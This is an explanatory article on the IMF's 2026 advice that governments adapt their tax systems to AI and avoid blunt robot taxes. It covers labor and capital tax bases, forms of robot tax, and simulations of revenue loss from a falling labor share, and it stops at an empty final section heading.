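# The IMF's 2026 advice on taxes and AI: adapt the tax system, avoid a general robot tax

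## How do governments tax work and capital, and what is a robot tax?

A robot tax is a tax on machines or software that replace workers, or on firms for using them. The idea draws interest because governments in rich countries raise much of their revenue from labor income (wages, salaries and the part of self-employment earnings that comes from work). They raise much less from capital income, which people get from owning things (profits, dividends, interest, rents and capital gains). If artificial intelligence (AI) moved income from workers to the owners of machines, these governments could lose revenue even while their economies grew. In 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) urged governments to adapt their tax systems to that risk, and its staff advised against a general robot tax, which would cover all labor-replacing technology.

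Governments agreed to create the IMF at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, and it now has some 190 member countries. It lends to members that cannot pay their foreign bills, reviews each member's economy (usually once a year), and sends specialists to help finance ministries and tax offices. It levies no taxes and cannot order a member to change one, so members are free to ignore its tax advice. Borrowers have less freedom to do so, because the IMF pays out most loans in installments and ties them to conditions, which can include tax reforms, though the country's own legislature still passes the law.

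### The main taxes and who pays them

Individuals pay personal income tax on their wages and, in most countries, on pensions and at least some of their interest, dividends, rents and capital gains. The tax therefore falls on both work and capital, but mostly on work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, gathered figures from 29 of them and found that employment was the largest source of personal income tax in every one (OECD, 2025). On average, the tax on employment income raised 6.0% of gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's yearly output) and the tax on capital income about 0.5%, out of 8.6% for personal income tax as a whole.

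Income from work is not always easy to separate from income from capital, because people who own the company they work for can often choose whether to pay themselves in wages or profits. In the Netherlands, the share of personal income tax that came from employment fell from 64.2% in 2022 to 56.0% in 2023, while the self-employment share rose from 21.9% to 28.9%. The shares shifted because owners of closely held businesses were paying out profits to themselves ahead of a 2024 tax reform, not because work had changed that much in a year.

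Payroll taxes, which most countries call social security contributions, fall almost entirely on work. American rates are 12.4% of earnings for Social Security, the public pension system, and 2.9% for Medicare, the health program for older people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Tax System in 2022*. Only the Social Security tax has a yearly cap on the wages it applies to. Employer and employee each pay half, but most economists think that workers bear much of the employer's half too, because employers offset it by paying lower wages. Payroll taxes are larger than income tax for most American taxpayers, according to Marples and McDermott (2024) in *Overview of the Federal Tax System*. They also make the welfare state depend on wages, and labor income is the main source of money for social protection in most of the countries that the OECD's *Financing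 of Social Protection* (2026) covers.

Companies pay corporate income tax on their profit, which is sales minus wages, materials, interest and other costs. Because a machine lasts, the firm normally deducts its price over several years. Some governments allow expensing, which lets the firm deduct the full price in the year of purchase. Corporate tax initially falls on capital, but economists disagree about how much of it workers eventually bear through lower investment and lower pay. When the company distributes its profit, shareholders may owe personal income tax on the dividend, so the same profit can be taxed twice. An OECD working paper, *The taxation of labour vs. capital income*, found that in many countries capital income is still taxed less than wages when both taxes are counted, though the gap is smaller than under personal taxes alone.

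Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on spending. Every firm in the chain charges it and subtracts the VAT it has paid to its own suppliers. At a rate of 20%, a miller who sells flour for $40 before tax charges $8 in VAT and sends it to the government. A baker who turns the flour into bread and sells it for $100 before tax charges customers $20 in VAT, subtracts the $8 paid to the miller and sends the government $12. The government receives $20 in total, which is 20% of the bread's pre-tax price, and the customer bears all of it. The baker can also subtract the VAT on a new oven, so a well-run VAT does not discourage firms from buying equipment. The United States has no VAT. Its states and cities charge sales taxes, which are also meant to fall on the final buyer but lack this chain of subtractions.

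The labor share, a term that recurs in the debate over AI and taxes, is the part of national income that goes to pay for work. If a country earns $100 billion and $60 billion of it pays for work, the labor share is 60%.

An effective tax rate is tax as a share of the income being taxed. It can be based on the tax actually paid or the tax due on an extra investment or job. A firm that earns $100 from a machine and owes $12 in tax after deductions faces an effective rate of 12%, even if the rate in the law is 21%. Statisticians calculate similar rates for whole economies. For labor, they add the personal income tax on employment to social security contributions and divide the sum by everything employers spend on pay.

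Economic rent is profit above what was needed to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would have backed a project for a return of $8 and it earns $20, the rent is $12. In *The future of tax policy*, a Brookings Institution article, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) say possible sources of rent include land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits in AI. Tax designers are drawn to rent because the investor in the example would still have gone ahead after losing part of the $12. Korinek and Lockwood concede that it is hard to tell rent from an ordinary return in a real company's accounts.

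### Where the revenue comes from

As of September 2026, the OECD's latest full breakdown of its members' average revenue was for 2023. The first two columns below come from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) and cover all levels of government. The third covers only the US federal government in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, with shares calculated from the dollar amounts in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025).

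| Share of revenue, % | OECD average, 2023 | United States, all levels, 2023 | US federal, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| Social security contributions (US: payroll taxes) | 25.5 | 23.5 | 33.4 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Property taxes | 5.1 | 11.3 | none |
| Value-added tax | 20.5 | none | none |
| Other taxes on consumption | 10.8 | 16.6 | 3.7 (customs duties only) |
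| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The federal "everything else" includes excise taxes, estate and gift taxes, fees and fines, so the last rows are not perfectly comparable across the columns.

Tax systems vary widely across OECD countries. Denmark and Czechia both rely heavily on taxing wages, but Denmark raises 57.2% of its revenue from personal income tax and almost nothing from social security contributions, while Czechia raises 45.5% from contributions and 9.7% from personal income tax. Chile relies much less on wages, raising 41.6% of its revenue from VAT and only about 15% from personal income tax and social contributions together. Total revenue in 2024 ranged from 18.3% of GDP in Mexico to 45.2% in Denmark, with the United States at 25.6% and the OECD average at 34.1%.

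US federal receipts reached a record $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). The share from corporate tax seems to have fallen further. In the first seven months of that year, corporate receipts fell by 23%, while individual income taxes and payroll taxes each grew by 5%, as the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows. Corporate receipts had already dropped in fiscal 2025, partly because a July 2025 law gave companies larger deductions for certain investments. Corporate tax has also fallen over the long term, from 3.5% of GDP in 1962 to an estimated 1.2% in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context*.

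Writers on AI and taxes often say that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor. Analysts have to estimate this share because tax returns don't report it. Korinek and Lockwood start from congressional figures for 2023, when payroll taxes made up about 36% of federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49%. They count all of the payroll tax as tax on labor. They estimate that about one fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, and they assign the other four fifths, or about 39% of federal revenue, to labor. Adding the two gives about 75%. The same method gives 74% with the fiscal 2025 shares.

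The four-fifths figure is still rough. It includes tax on retirement income, but a retired teacher's pension does not shrink when a company replaces its clerks with software. It also excludes the earnings of many self-employed people, part of which is pay for work. Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation gave a larger figure in Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025), writing that roughly 85% of federal revenue comes from taxing people and their work. That figure counts all income tax and all payroll tax, including what shareholders pay on their dividends.

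The three-quarters figure covers only the US federal government, which relies unusually heavily on taxing labor. By the same method, labor's share of all American revenue, including state and local sales and property taxes, is roughly 55%, assuming that state income taxes split between labor and capital as the federal one does. For the average OECD country, social security contributions plus the employment part of personal income tax come to about 42% of revenue, or 45% if pensions count as labor, as they do in the American figure. The OECD's *Personal and property taxes* uses a wider category, "labour taxes", which includes all personal income tax, social security contributions and payroll taxes. By that definition, the average is about half. Labor is the largest single tax base by any of these measures, but Chile's government depends on it much less than the US federal government does.

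### What counts as a robot tax

Proposals for a robot tax work in different ways. The most literal kind taxes the machine itself, charging its owner a yearly fee for each robot or a percentage of its price. Korinek and Lockwood use the term in this sense, for a tax on owning or operating robotic equipment. Such a tax requires a legal definition of a robot. A factory welding arm is easy to identify and count, but software is harder because a firm may automate its bookkeeping by subscribing to a program that runs in another country, without owning any machine.

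A charge per displaced worker avoids that problem because it is based on the lost job. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earned $50,000. At the American payroll tax rates of 12.4% and 2.9%, the government loses $7,650 a year, plus any income tax the employee paid. The firm would have to make up some or all of that loss. But it is hard to prove that technology caused a job cut. Firms also cut jobs because of falling sales, mergers and moves abroad, and an employer has a strong incentive to name one of those causes instead. A start-up that relies on AI from its first day would owe nothing because it displaces none of its own workers, while an older competitor that automated the same work would have to pay.

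Governments can also tax automation by removing an existing deduction instead of creating a new tax. A company that buys a $100,000 machine and deducts the full price saves $21,000 at the US federal corporate rate of 21%. If the law denied the deduction for labor-replacing equipment, the machine would cost the company $21,000 more after tax. This is the easiest form of robot tax to introduce because tax offices already administer deductions, but the law would still have to separate equipment that replaces workers from equipment that helps them.

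Taxes on the services robots provide differ from taxes on the robots themselves. Korinek and Lockwood classify a levy on automated deliveries or AI customer support as a consumption tax when the final customer pays it. Such a levy does not affect the firm's decision to buy the machine. Compute taxes, which target computing power, and token taxes, which target the output of AI models, are separate proposals.

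The idea of a robot tax became widely known in one week of February 2017. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, had drafted a report on civil law rules for robots. It suggested that companies might have to disclose how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figure to set taxes and social security contributions. On February 16 the Parliament voted for Europe-wide rules on robots, covering matters such as liability for accidents, but rejected the tax idea. At almost the same time, the news site Quartz published an interview with Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Gates argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security tax on it, and that a robot doing the same work should be taxed at a similar level. He wanted to spend the money on jobs that need people, such as teaching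 and care for the elderly. He was also willing to let the tax slow automation, which most economists would consider a drawback.

In August of that year, South Korea's government proposed reducing a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called the plan the world's first robot tax, although it included no new tax.

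## What did the IMF say in 2026, and with what authority?

News accounts of the IMF's position on AI and taxes draw on two documents with different authors and purposes. In April 2026, IMF staff members reporting on a workshop advised governments to avoid "blunt" robot taxes and to strengthen taxes on individuals' capital income (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*). On October 15, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, published a blog post on the risks and promise of AI, urging governments to keep their tax systems from excessively favoring or impeding automation (Georgieva 2026, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*). She argued neither for nor against a robot tax and proposed no change in how governments tax capital income.

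### The April note and its two scenarios

The IMF held the workshop on December 10 and 11, 2025, with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia. Anton Korinek, co-author of the Brookings article on tax policy, heads the initiative and helped organize the event. On the first day, economists and AI specialists presented research on growth, jobs, competition and governance. On the second day, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders split into six groups for a closed-door exercise on two imagined futures. Each group first discussed what would happen if governments changed nothing, and then how governments might respond.

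The outside participants came from universities, think tanks, the US Federal Reserve and the AI company Google DeepMind. The list of institutions includes no finance ministry, no tax office and no institution from a developing country. The organizers applied the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot tell whether a given point about taxes came from a tax specialist, an AI researcher or an IMF economist.

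Both scenarios look five years ahead and assume the same rapid technical progress. AI matches human experts within that time, and by the early 2030s it is technically able to do most cognitive and physical work, with the help of robots. The organizers took this timeline from the heads of leading AI companies. Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that it is much faster than the median economic forecast, and explain that the exercise was meant to prepare for events outside the normal range. The scenarios differ only in how the technology spreads through firms and countries.

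In the "baseline diffusion" scenario, AI spreads slowly and unevenly. Many governments restrict it and protect existing jobs. Licensing rules and requirements for human supervision slow its spread in services, while safety standards slow the use of robots in mines, factories and construction. In 2027 investors begin to doubt the AI companies' projections, and firms that raised money to build data centers get into trouble. Workers still lose jobs, and younger workers are at greater risk because licensing, unions and political protection shield many older ones.

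In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, governments impose few limits and AI agents help spread the technology. Robots build more robots, and some companies have few or no employees. Companies in many parts of the economy still employ people, but increasingly by choice rather than necessity. A few large AI firms hold much of the economic power.

Forecasters normally use "baseline" for the outcome they consider most likely, but Barhoumi and colleagues attach no probability to either scenario and warn policymakers against assuming any single AI future. The exercise also produced no estimate of lost revenue. It records what a group of informed people expected to follow from an assumption about technology, so it is weak evidence of how large the tax problem will be or when it will arrive.

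### What the staff wrote about taxes

The note's core tax advice is one paragraph of six sentences. It starts from the staff's expectation that employment and wage income will fall, shrinking the base of the personal income tax. A tax base is the total of incomes, sales or assets that a government taxes. The staff expect some remaining workers to earn more, but not enough to make up for the loss.

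They then consider the obvious replacement, a higher corporate income tax, and conclude that it may offset only part of the loss because capital can move abroad, a few firms dominate the market, and countries compete for investment by keeping taxes low. The problem is worse in the runaway scenario, and worst for AI-using countries, which the paragraph doesn't name but describes as mainly buying AI services from abroad and producing few themselves.

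The staff conclude from this that tax systems should do more to capture economic rents while distorting investment decisions as little as possible. A tax distorts an investment decision when it leads a firm to drop or change a project it would otherwise have carried out. A tax on economic rents can in principle avoid this. The staff do not specify how to capture these rents. A special tax on very high profits and a tax on land would both fit their wording.

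The advice that drew most attention is in the last sentence of the paragraph and has three parts. First, governments should avoid blunt "robot taxes". The staff don't define "blunt" or "robot taxes". "Blunt" most naturally means a tax on all labor-replacing technology, whatever its effects, so their view of a narrower tax is unclear. In that paragraph they give no argument against robot taxes and cite no research. IMF staff had dealt with the subject in a 2024 paper on fiscal policy and generative AI, and two people who worked on it, Era Dabla-Norris and Anh Nguyen, also worked on the note. The note comes closest to giving a reason in a passage on jobs, which recommends helping workers move to new work, through retraining, better job matching and wage insurance, rather than trying to impede the technology.

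Second, governments should strengthen capital income taxation "at the individual level", with safeguards against base erosion. That means taxing the people who receive the income as well as the companies they own. This advice follows from the staff's doubts about corporate tax, because a company can often move its profits abroad more easily than a shareholder can move abroad. Base erosion is the loss of taxable income when people relabel it, defer it or shift it to another country. For example, an owner might leave profits inside a company for years to delay tax on dividends.

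Third, tax offices should use AI themselves to improve compliance and catch evasion.

The staff call all three steps important "across scenarios", so they do not regard them as emergency measures for mass unemployment. In both scenarios, however, AI is extremely capable. The groups did not work through a future in which technical progress stalls, so the exercise offers little guidance on whether the same tax changes would be worth making then.

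In the note, Barhoumi and colleagues expect governments to spend more on displaced workers just as tax revenue from wages weakens. Unemployment insurance and other benefits that depend on a person's work record would reach fewer of the people who need them, so the staff want governments to loosen the link between benefits and employment. In more extreme cases, they expect pressure for something like a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They also see a role for public investment in energy, data centers and internet connections, but warn that many governments may not be able to afford it.

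### What Georgieva wrote in October

Georgieva published her post while finance ministers and central bankers were in Bangkok for the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Most of it is about subjects other than taxes, such as the borrowing behind the data center boom, the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the electricity that poorer countries need before they can use AI. Taxes come up under each of her three priorities for governments: keeping the economy and the financial system stable, helping firms adopt AI, and supporting workers.

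Under stability, Georgieva asks governments to reexamine their medium-term budget plans. She writes that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, but could also "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". Governments, already heavily indebted, will also need money for infrastructure, training and help for the most vulnerable. She shares the concern in the April note but presents it as a possibility. The staff wrote that erosion of the labor tax base "will necessitate" changes because they were describing scenarios in which AI had already displaced many workers.

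Georgieva's line about automation is part of her advice on jobs, alongside unemployment insurance and retraining. She advises against excessively favoring or impeding automation. A government can favor it by letting firms deduct the full price of a machine at once while charging payroll tax on every worker, or impede it by charging firms a yearly fee for each robot. The word "excessively" allows some tilt either way, but Georgieva doesn't say how much.

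A general robot tax is hard to reconcile with the second half of her advice, at least in a country whose tax code now treats workers and machines alike. Where the code already favors machines, though, a government could cite the first half to support cutting a deduction for labor-replacing equipment, which is one form of robot tax. Her principle is therefore compatible with some measures that people call robot taxes.

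Her remaining mention of taxes is about business in general. She wants governments to modernize their tax systems and insolvency laws so that it is easier for new firms to enter a market and for failing ones to leave.

Georgieva cites IMF research finding that about 40% of jobs worldwide, and about 60% in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. Exposure means that AI could change the work, for better or worse, and many exposed jobs will survive. She sees "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, although IMF researchers found that employer demand in the most exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific had fallen by about 10%.

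### Her other remarks that month

Three days before the post, at an October 12 panel titled "Small AI: More and Better Jobs", Georgieva described AI as a "slow-moving tsunami". These became her most quoted words on the subject, and The Irish Times used them in the headline of *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in January she had already compared AI's effect on people entering the labor market to a tsunami.

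Thai PBS, Thailand's public broadcaster, gives the fullest account of the fiscal part of her remarks in *เตือนสึนามิ AI เปลี่ยนโลก กระทบตำแหน่งงาน 40% ทั่วโลก*. Georgieva asked governments to study what is happening in the labor market, to rethink education so that people keep learning throughout their careers, and to face the consequences for public finances. She argued that governments raise most of their revenue by taxing people. If demand for workers falls while the role of capital grows, she said, governments will have to ask what they can tax instead, and workers will have to ask where their income will come from.

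Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, gives a somewhat different version in Fortune, in which disruption to jobs leads people to spend less, which reduces tax revenue. Both effects could occur together. Lower wages reduce income and payroll taxes directly, while lower spending reduces VAT and sales taxes. The IMF chief does not propose a new tax in either account.

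At the same event she called it a myth that AI is shrinking the demand for people. She said AI is shifting that demand for now, though this might change. She drew on an IMF study of the United States, which found that about 10% of jobs call for AI or other advanced skills and pay well, that routine jobs are disappearing, that low-paid work in construction and services is growing, and that total employment rose. Her warning about tax revenue was therefore about what may happen later, since her evidence pointed more to a change in the kind of work people do than to a loss of work. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Singapore's president, shared the stage and did not accept the tsunami comparison. According to Thai PBS, he expected AI to spread gradually through the economy, leaving some time to adapt.

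Her other appearances that week were mostly about debt and safety. At a press briefing on October 14, she called on governments to repair their finances by raising revenue, spending more sensibly and managing public money better, according to the Thai news site ThaiPublica's *IMF จี้ทั่วโลกเร่งซ่อม "ฐานะการคลัง"* (2026). She was answering a question about bond yields and trade surpluses, not proposing a tax on AI. She repeated the demand for lower deficits on October 16 in her yearly address to the IMF's Board of Governors, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026).

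Later that day, Georgieva joined a panel with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and compared AI development to a Formula 1 race without barriers to protect the crowd. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, covered the panel for the Associated Press and quoted her view that the net effect on jobs was positive. A Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026), focused on her support for industry self-regulation with input from key governments. Neither report contains a tax proposal.

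### How much weight the documents carry

The IMF's formal decisions come from its Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent the member countries. The managing director chairs the board and heads the staff. The staff publish much research and advice that the directors never vote on, including the April note. It appeared in IMF Notes, a series meant to circulate short analyses quickly. Its disclaimer attributes the views in it to the authors alone, not to the IMF, the Executive Board or IMF management. Management includes Georgieva, so the note does not prove that she opposes robot taxes.

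The note may still have practical influence. Dabla-Norris, who guided the work, is a deputy director of the Fiscal Affairs Department, the part of the IMF that advises finance ministries on tax. The department's economists could well give similar advice when a government asks about taxing AI.

Georgieva's post has more political weight because she runs the institution and meets ministers regularly. But a blog post does not need a vote of the Executive Board either, and it does not change the terms of any IMF loan, which the board approves country by country. Some members disagreed with her emphasis, including the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder. AsiaOne reported that Erin Browne, an undersecretary at the US Treasury, complained that week that the IMF was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to the chance that AI would lift growth.

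Short press summaries tend to lose these distinctions. In *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*, Mann (2026) reported in The Rio Times that the IMF proposes no AI tax but wants tax systems to adapt. That is accurate, but it doesn't mean the IMF opposes any AI tax. The staff opposed only blunt robot taxes, and their wish to capture more economic rent could lead to heavier taxes on the most profitable AI companies.

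Neither document gives a tax rate, a revenue target or a timetable. The staff do not specify which kinds of personal capital income governments should tax more heavily, and Georgieva does not explain how a finance ministry would measure whether its tax code favors automation too much. Barhoumi and colleagues leave some of the groundwork for such figures to future work, whose priorities include budget scenarios with a lasting fall in labor's share of income.

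## How could AI shrink tax revenue while the economy grows?

The IMF staff did not estimate how much revenue governments would lose if AI moved income from workers to the more lightly taxed owners of software and machines. Other researchers' estimates range from a 15% fall in revenue over ten years to a large improvement in public finances. Much depends on whether total pay shrinks or only grows more slowly than profits.

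### What happens to the tax on a job

If a country taxes labor income at 35% and capital income at 15%, the government collects $35 when a person earns $100 for doing a job. If the employer automates the job at almost no cost and keeps the $100 as profit, the government collects $15. National income is the same, but revenue is $20 lower. These rates are not far from European ones. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average rates in the European Union in 2023 at 37.0% on labor and 19.6% on capital.

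In the United States, the gap between taxes on labor and capital is harder to see in the tax code. The top federal rate is 37% on labor income, 21% on corporate profit and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). An investor who bears both the corporate and capital gains taxes pays about 40%, more than the top rate on wages. But Americans hold much of their capital in tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments, so the average rate on capital is much lower.

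The loss also depends on whose jobs disappear. Most income taxes take a larger share of high salaries than of low ones, so Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organization RAND, expect the loss of well-paid white-collar jobs to hurt US federal revenue disproportionately. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider the possibility that AI mostly displaces low-paid workers. Those workers' average federal income tax rate might be close to the rate on capital income or even below it, in which case shifting income from them to capital would reduce income tax revenue little. The government would still lose their payroll tax.

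A displaced worker who finds another job at the same pay brings the $35 back. Price and Suresh think that even then, the transition would cause a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession.

The $15 in the example depends on the profit staying in the country. If the employer pays the $100 to a foreign company for an AI service, it has no extra profit to report at home, and its own government may collect nothing. AI-using countries face this risk most.

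Competition may also force the employer to pass the savings on to customers. Suppose people stop paying $100 for a translation because a free AI service does it equally well. The government loses the tax on the translator's income and any VAT on the bill. But the customers will probably spend most of the $100 on something else, which creates other taxable income and VAT, so the government's net loss is smaller.

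The revenue loss would be larger if prices fell across the whole economy. Price and Suresh consider a future where companies sell highly capable AI at about the cost of running it. Cheap AI services then undercut many existing firms and shrink profit margins, and federal revenue in dollars could fall even if people could buy as much as before. The government's existing debt would not shrink with prices. An AI monopoly would be worse for customers but would leave large profits to tax. Even so, they calculate that the US would have to roughly double its corporate tax rates to match its rates on labor.

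Meanwhile, governments would have to spend more on unemployment benefits, retraining and health coverage for people who lose their jobs. An opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) put these costs at 15% to 40% of the new tax revenue AI would bring the United States, and at more than 100% if the government also introduced a universal benefit. In one of the article's two scenarios, 2 to 3 million people are out of work at any time, and in the other, 4 to 5 million young people start in lower-paid jobs or find none.

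### How much growth makes up for a lower labor share

A simple formula gives the effect on a whole country's revenue from taxes on income:

Revenue as a share of income = labor tax rate × labor share + capital tax rate × (1 − labor share)

With tax rates of 35% on labor income and 15% on capital income, and a labor share of 60%, the government collects 21% of national income from labor and 6% from capital, or 27% in all. If the labor share falls to 50%, it collects 17.5% from labor and 7.5% from capital, or 25% in all. Total revenue then falls if the economy grows by less than 8% (27 ÷ 25 − 1).

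The table repeats the calculation with other rates and a larger shift. The labor share starts at 60% in every row.

| Tax rates on labor and capital | Labor share falls to | Revenue before, % of income | Revenue after, % of income | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 15% | 50% | 27.0 | 25.0 | 8% |
| 35% and 15% | 40% | 27.0 | 23.0 | 17% |
| 30% and 20% | 50% | 26.0 | 25.0 | 4% |
| 25% and 25% | 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 | none |
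| 37% and 19.6% (EU, 2023) | 50% | 30.0 | 28.3 | 6% |
| 35% and 15%, but the added profits escape tax | 50% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 15% |

The gap between the tax rates on labor and capital matters more than their level. If a country taxes both at the same rate, it loses no revenue when income shifts from labor to capital. A country that cannot tax the new profits at all needs almost twice as much growth to keep its revenue from falling as one that taxes them at 15%.

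Growth of 8% is not much if the shift takes a decade. An economy that grows 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years. If the labor share fell from 60% to 50% over that time, its tax revenue would still be 13% higher than at the start. If the economy grew only 0.5% a year, revenue would be almost 3% lower than at the start.

A finance ministry might prefer to compare its revenue with what it would have collected without AI. In that case, AI itself has to add the 8%. Georgieva estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth, which would make the economy about 5% larger after a decade than it would have been without AI. If the labor share also fell by ten points, revenue would be about 3% lower than without AI. If AI instead added one point a year, revenue would be about 2% higher.

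Ten points would be a very large fall by past standards. Bastani and colleagues cite research that found labor's share of corporate income fell about 5 points worldwide between 1975 and 2012. They also note that AI might automate a wider range of tasks than earlier technologies, and faster.

At fixed tax rates, a smaller labor share reduces revenue in money terms only if workers as a group earn less than before. If pay lags behind profits without falling, revenue grows, but more slowly than the economy. For example, if total pay stays at $60 while capital income rises from $40 to $60, the labor share drops to 50%, but revenue rises from $27 to $30. In the break-even case, where the economy grows by only 8%, total pay drops from $60 to $54, which cancels out the extra revenue from capital income.

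The formula leaves out VAT and other taxes on spending, which raise money whether the buyer's income comes from wages or dividends. A government that relies heavily on VAT, like Chile's, is therefore less exposed. But it is not fully protected, because wealthy owners of capital tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers do.

### Simulations for rich countries

The Windfall Trust, an organization concerned with how societies would cope if AI displaced many workers, simulated an "average OECD country" under six scenarios. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, counts the shift from wages to profits, the movement of profits abroad, the gains that consumers receive as lower prices or free services, and the cost of supporting displaced workers. Total revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions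 to 15% lower under the least favorable. With support for displaced workers included, the net loss is as much as 28%, even though the paper describes its spending assumptions as relatively modest. If the 15% and 28% figures come from the same scenario, this support costs nearly as much as the lost revenue.

Ieong and colleagues do not offer these results as predictions, and they published a simulator in which users can change the assumptions. They expect results in individual countries to differ widely from the average, depending on a country's tax system, its trade, the age of its population and how much room it has in its budget.

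Adrian Brown, the trust's founder and chief executive, gave lower figures in October at a session on taxation during the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok. According to the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews, he described a case in which AI displaces about 30% of workers within ten years. In that case, government revenue falls by 3% to 4%, or by about 8% if profits also move abroad. Higher welfare spending brings the total pressure on the budget to double digits. Brown urged every government to start testing how well its finances would withstand such a shock.

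The two sets of figures are compatible because Brown's 3% to 4% and 8% both fall between the trust's best scenario, in which revenue is flat, and its worst, in which revenue falls 15%. He was probably describing a case near the middle. The 15% and 28% losses result when the unfavorable assumptions hold at the same time.

His figures also suggest how much of the loss the trust expects other forces to offset. In the worked example above, suppose that 30% of workers lose average-paying jobs and never work again, and that their former pay becomes profit. The labor share then falls from 60% to 42%, and revenue falls from 27% to 23.4% of income, a loss of 13%. To reduce that loss to 3% or 4%, the economy would have to grow by about 11%, or many of the displaced workers would have to find other work. The percentage loss over ten years would also be smaller than the loss in the final year, because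 displacement builds up gradually. If the loss grows steadily from zero, a government that is 8% short over the decade is about 16% short by the end of it.

In *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025) estimated how much each additional percentage point of unemployment raises government spending in each OECD country. They then calculated how much extra economic growth would cover the cost of a rise in unemployment of up to 20 points. For Australia, a rise of 12.5 points would require about a quarter of a percentage point of extra growth a year.

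If AI adds only 0.1% a year to growth, the cautious estimate of the economist Daron Acemoglu, some countries would be unable to cover the cost of a large rise in unemployment. If it adds more than 1% a year, as a second forecast suggests, every country could cover even a 20-percentage-point rise. France, Belgium and Finland are among the most exposed because they support the unemployed generously.

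These results look reassuring mainly because Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues assume that a 1% larger economy always brings in 1% more revenue. This leaves out the effect on revenue of income shifting from labor to capital. In the worked example, the economy grew by 8% but revenue did not grow. Under their assumption, there would be 8% more revenue to spend on the unemployed. They acknowledge that the assumption may overstate what growth can pay for. They also use spending data from 2019, hold the cost of each percentage point of unemployment constant, and look at a single year, so their analysis does not include debt building up over time.

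A separate calculation estimates the cost of paying $1,000 a month to all, half or a tenth of the workforce. The payments would strain the poorer OECD countries most, since the same amount is a larger share of their national income. Support on that scale could make a manageable loss unmanageable, whatever happened to revenue.

### Growth also raises the demand for public services

Bastani and colleagues modeled taxes and public spending together for the European Union. In their main scenario, machines and software take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and another 2.5% of tasks in public services such as health care and education. Output grows by 12%, capital income by 23% and wages by 2.8%. Wages rise because the model assumes full employment and unlimited investment at a constant cost of capital.

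Revenue grows in this scenario, but less than the economy does. The labor share falls by about 4.5 points, and since the EU taxes labor 17.4 points more heavily than capital, revenue as a share of output falls by about 0.8 points, as the simple formula predicts. Public services also become slightly more expensive compared with other goods, because nurses and teachers have to receive raises in line with other workers while their work is harder to automate. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, adds less than 0.1% of output to the deficit. In total the deficit grows by 0.87% of output, roughly two thirds of the increase in age-related public spending that the European Commission projects for 2022 to 2070.

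That result depends on the government expanding public services, such as schools and hospitals, as people become richer and want more of them. If it provides the same services, the deficit shrinks by 1.54% of output. The extra growth could pay for services to expand by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

Under the same scenario, the effect on the deficit varies across EU countries, mostly because the gap between their tax rates on labor and capital differs. Slovakia taxes labor 29 percentage points more heavily than capital, and its deficit grows by 1.43% of output. In Luxembourg, the gap is only 7 points and the deficit grows by 0.41% of output.

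Foreign ownership makes a larger difference than any of these national gaps. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds, and the income from it escapes the country's taxes, the EU's deficit grows by 2.9% of output, and holding public services constant no longer helps. If governments can tax that income where the capital is used, the deficit grows by 0.8% of output, or by 0.2% if they also hold public services constant.

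The main results assume that governments raise pensions and other cash benefits as fast as the economy grows. If benefits rise only with prices, spending on them falls by about 2% of output in the main scenario, and if they rise with wages, by about 1.5%. Either fall would more than cancel the increase in the deficit, but pensioners' benefits would grow more slowly than the economy. The model also leaves out unemployment, which is the largest cost in the Harvard simulations.

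### The case that growth outweighs the loss

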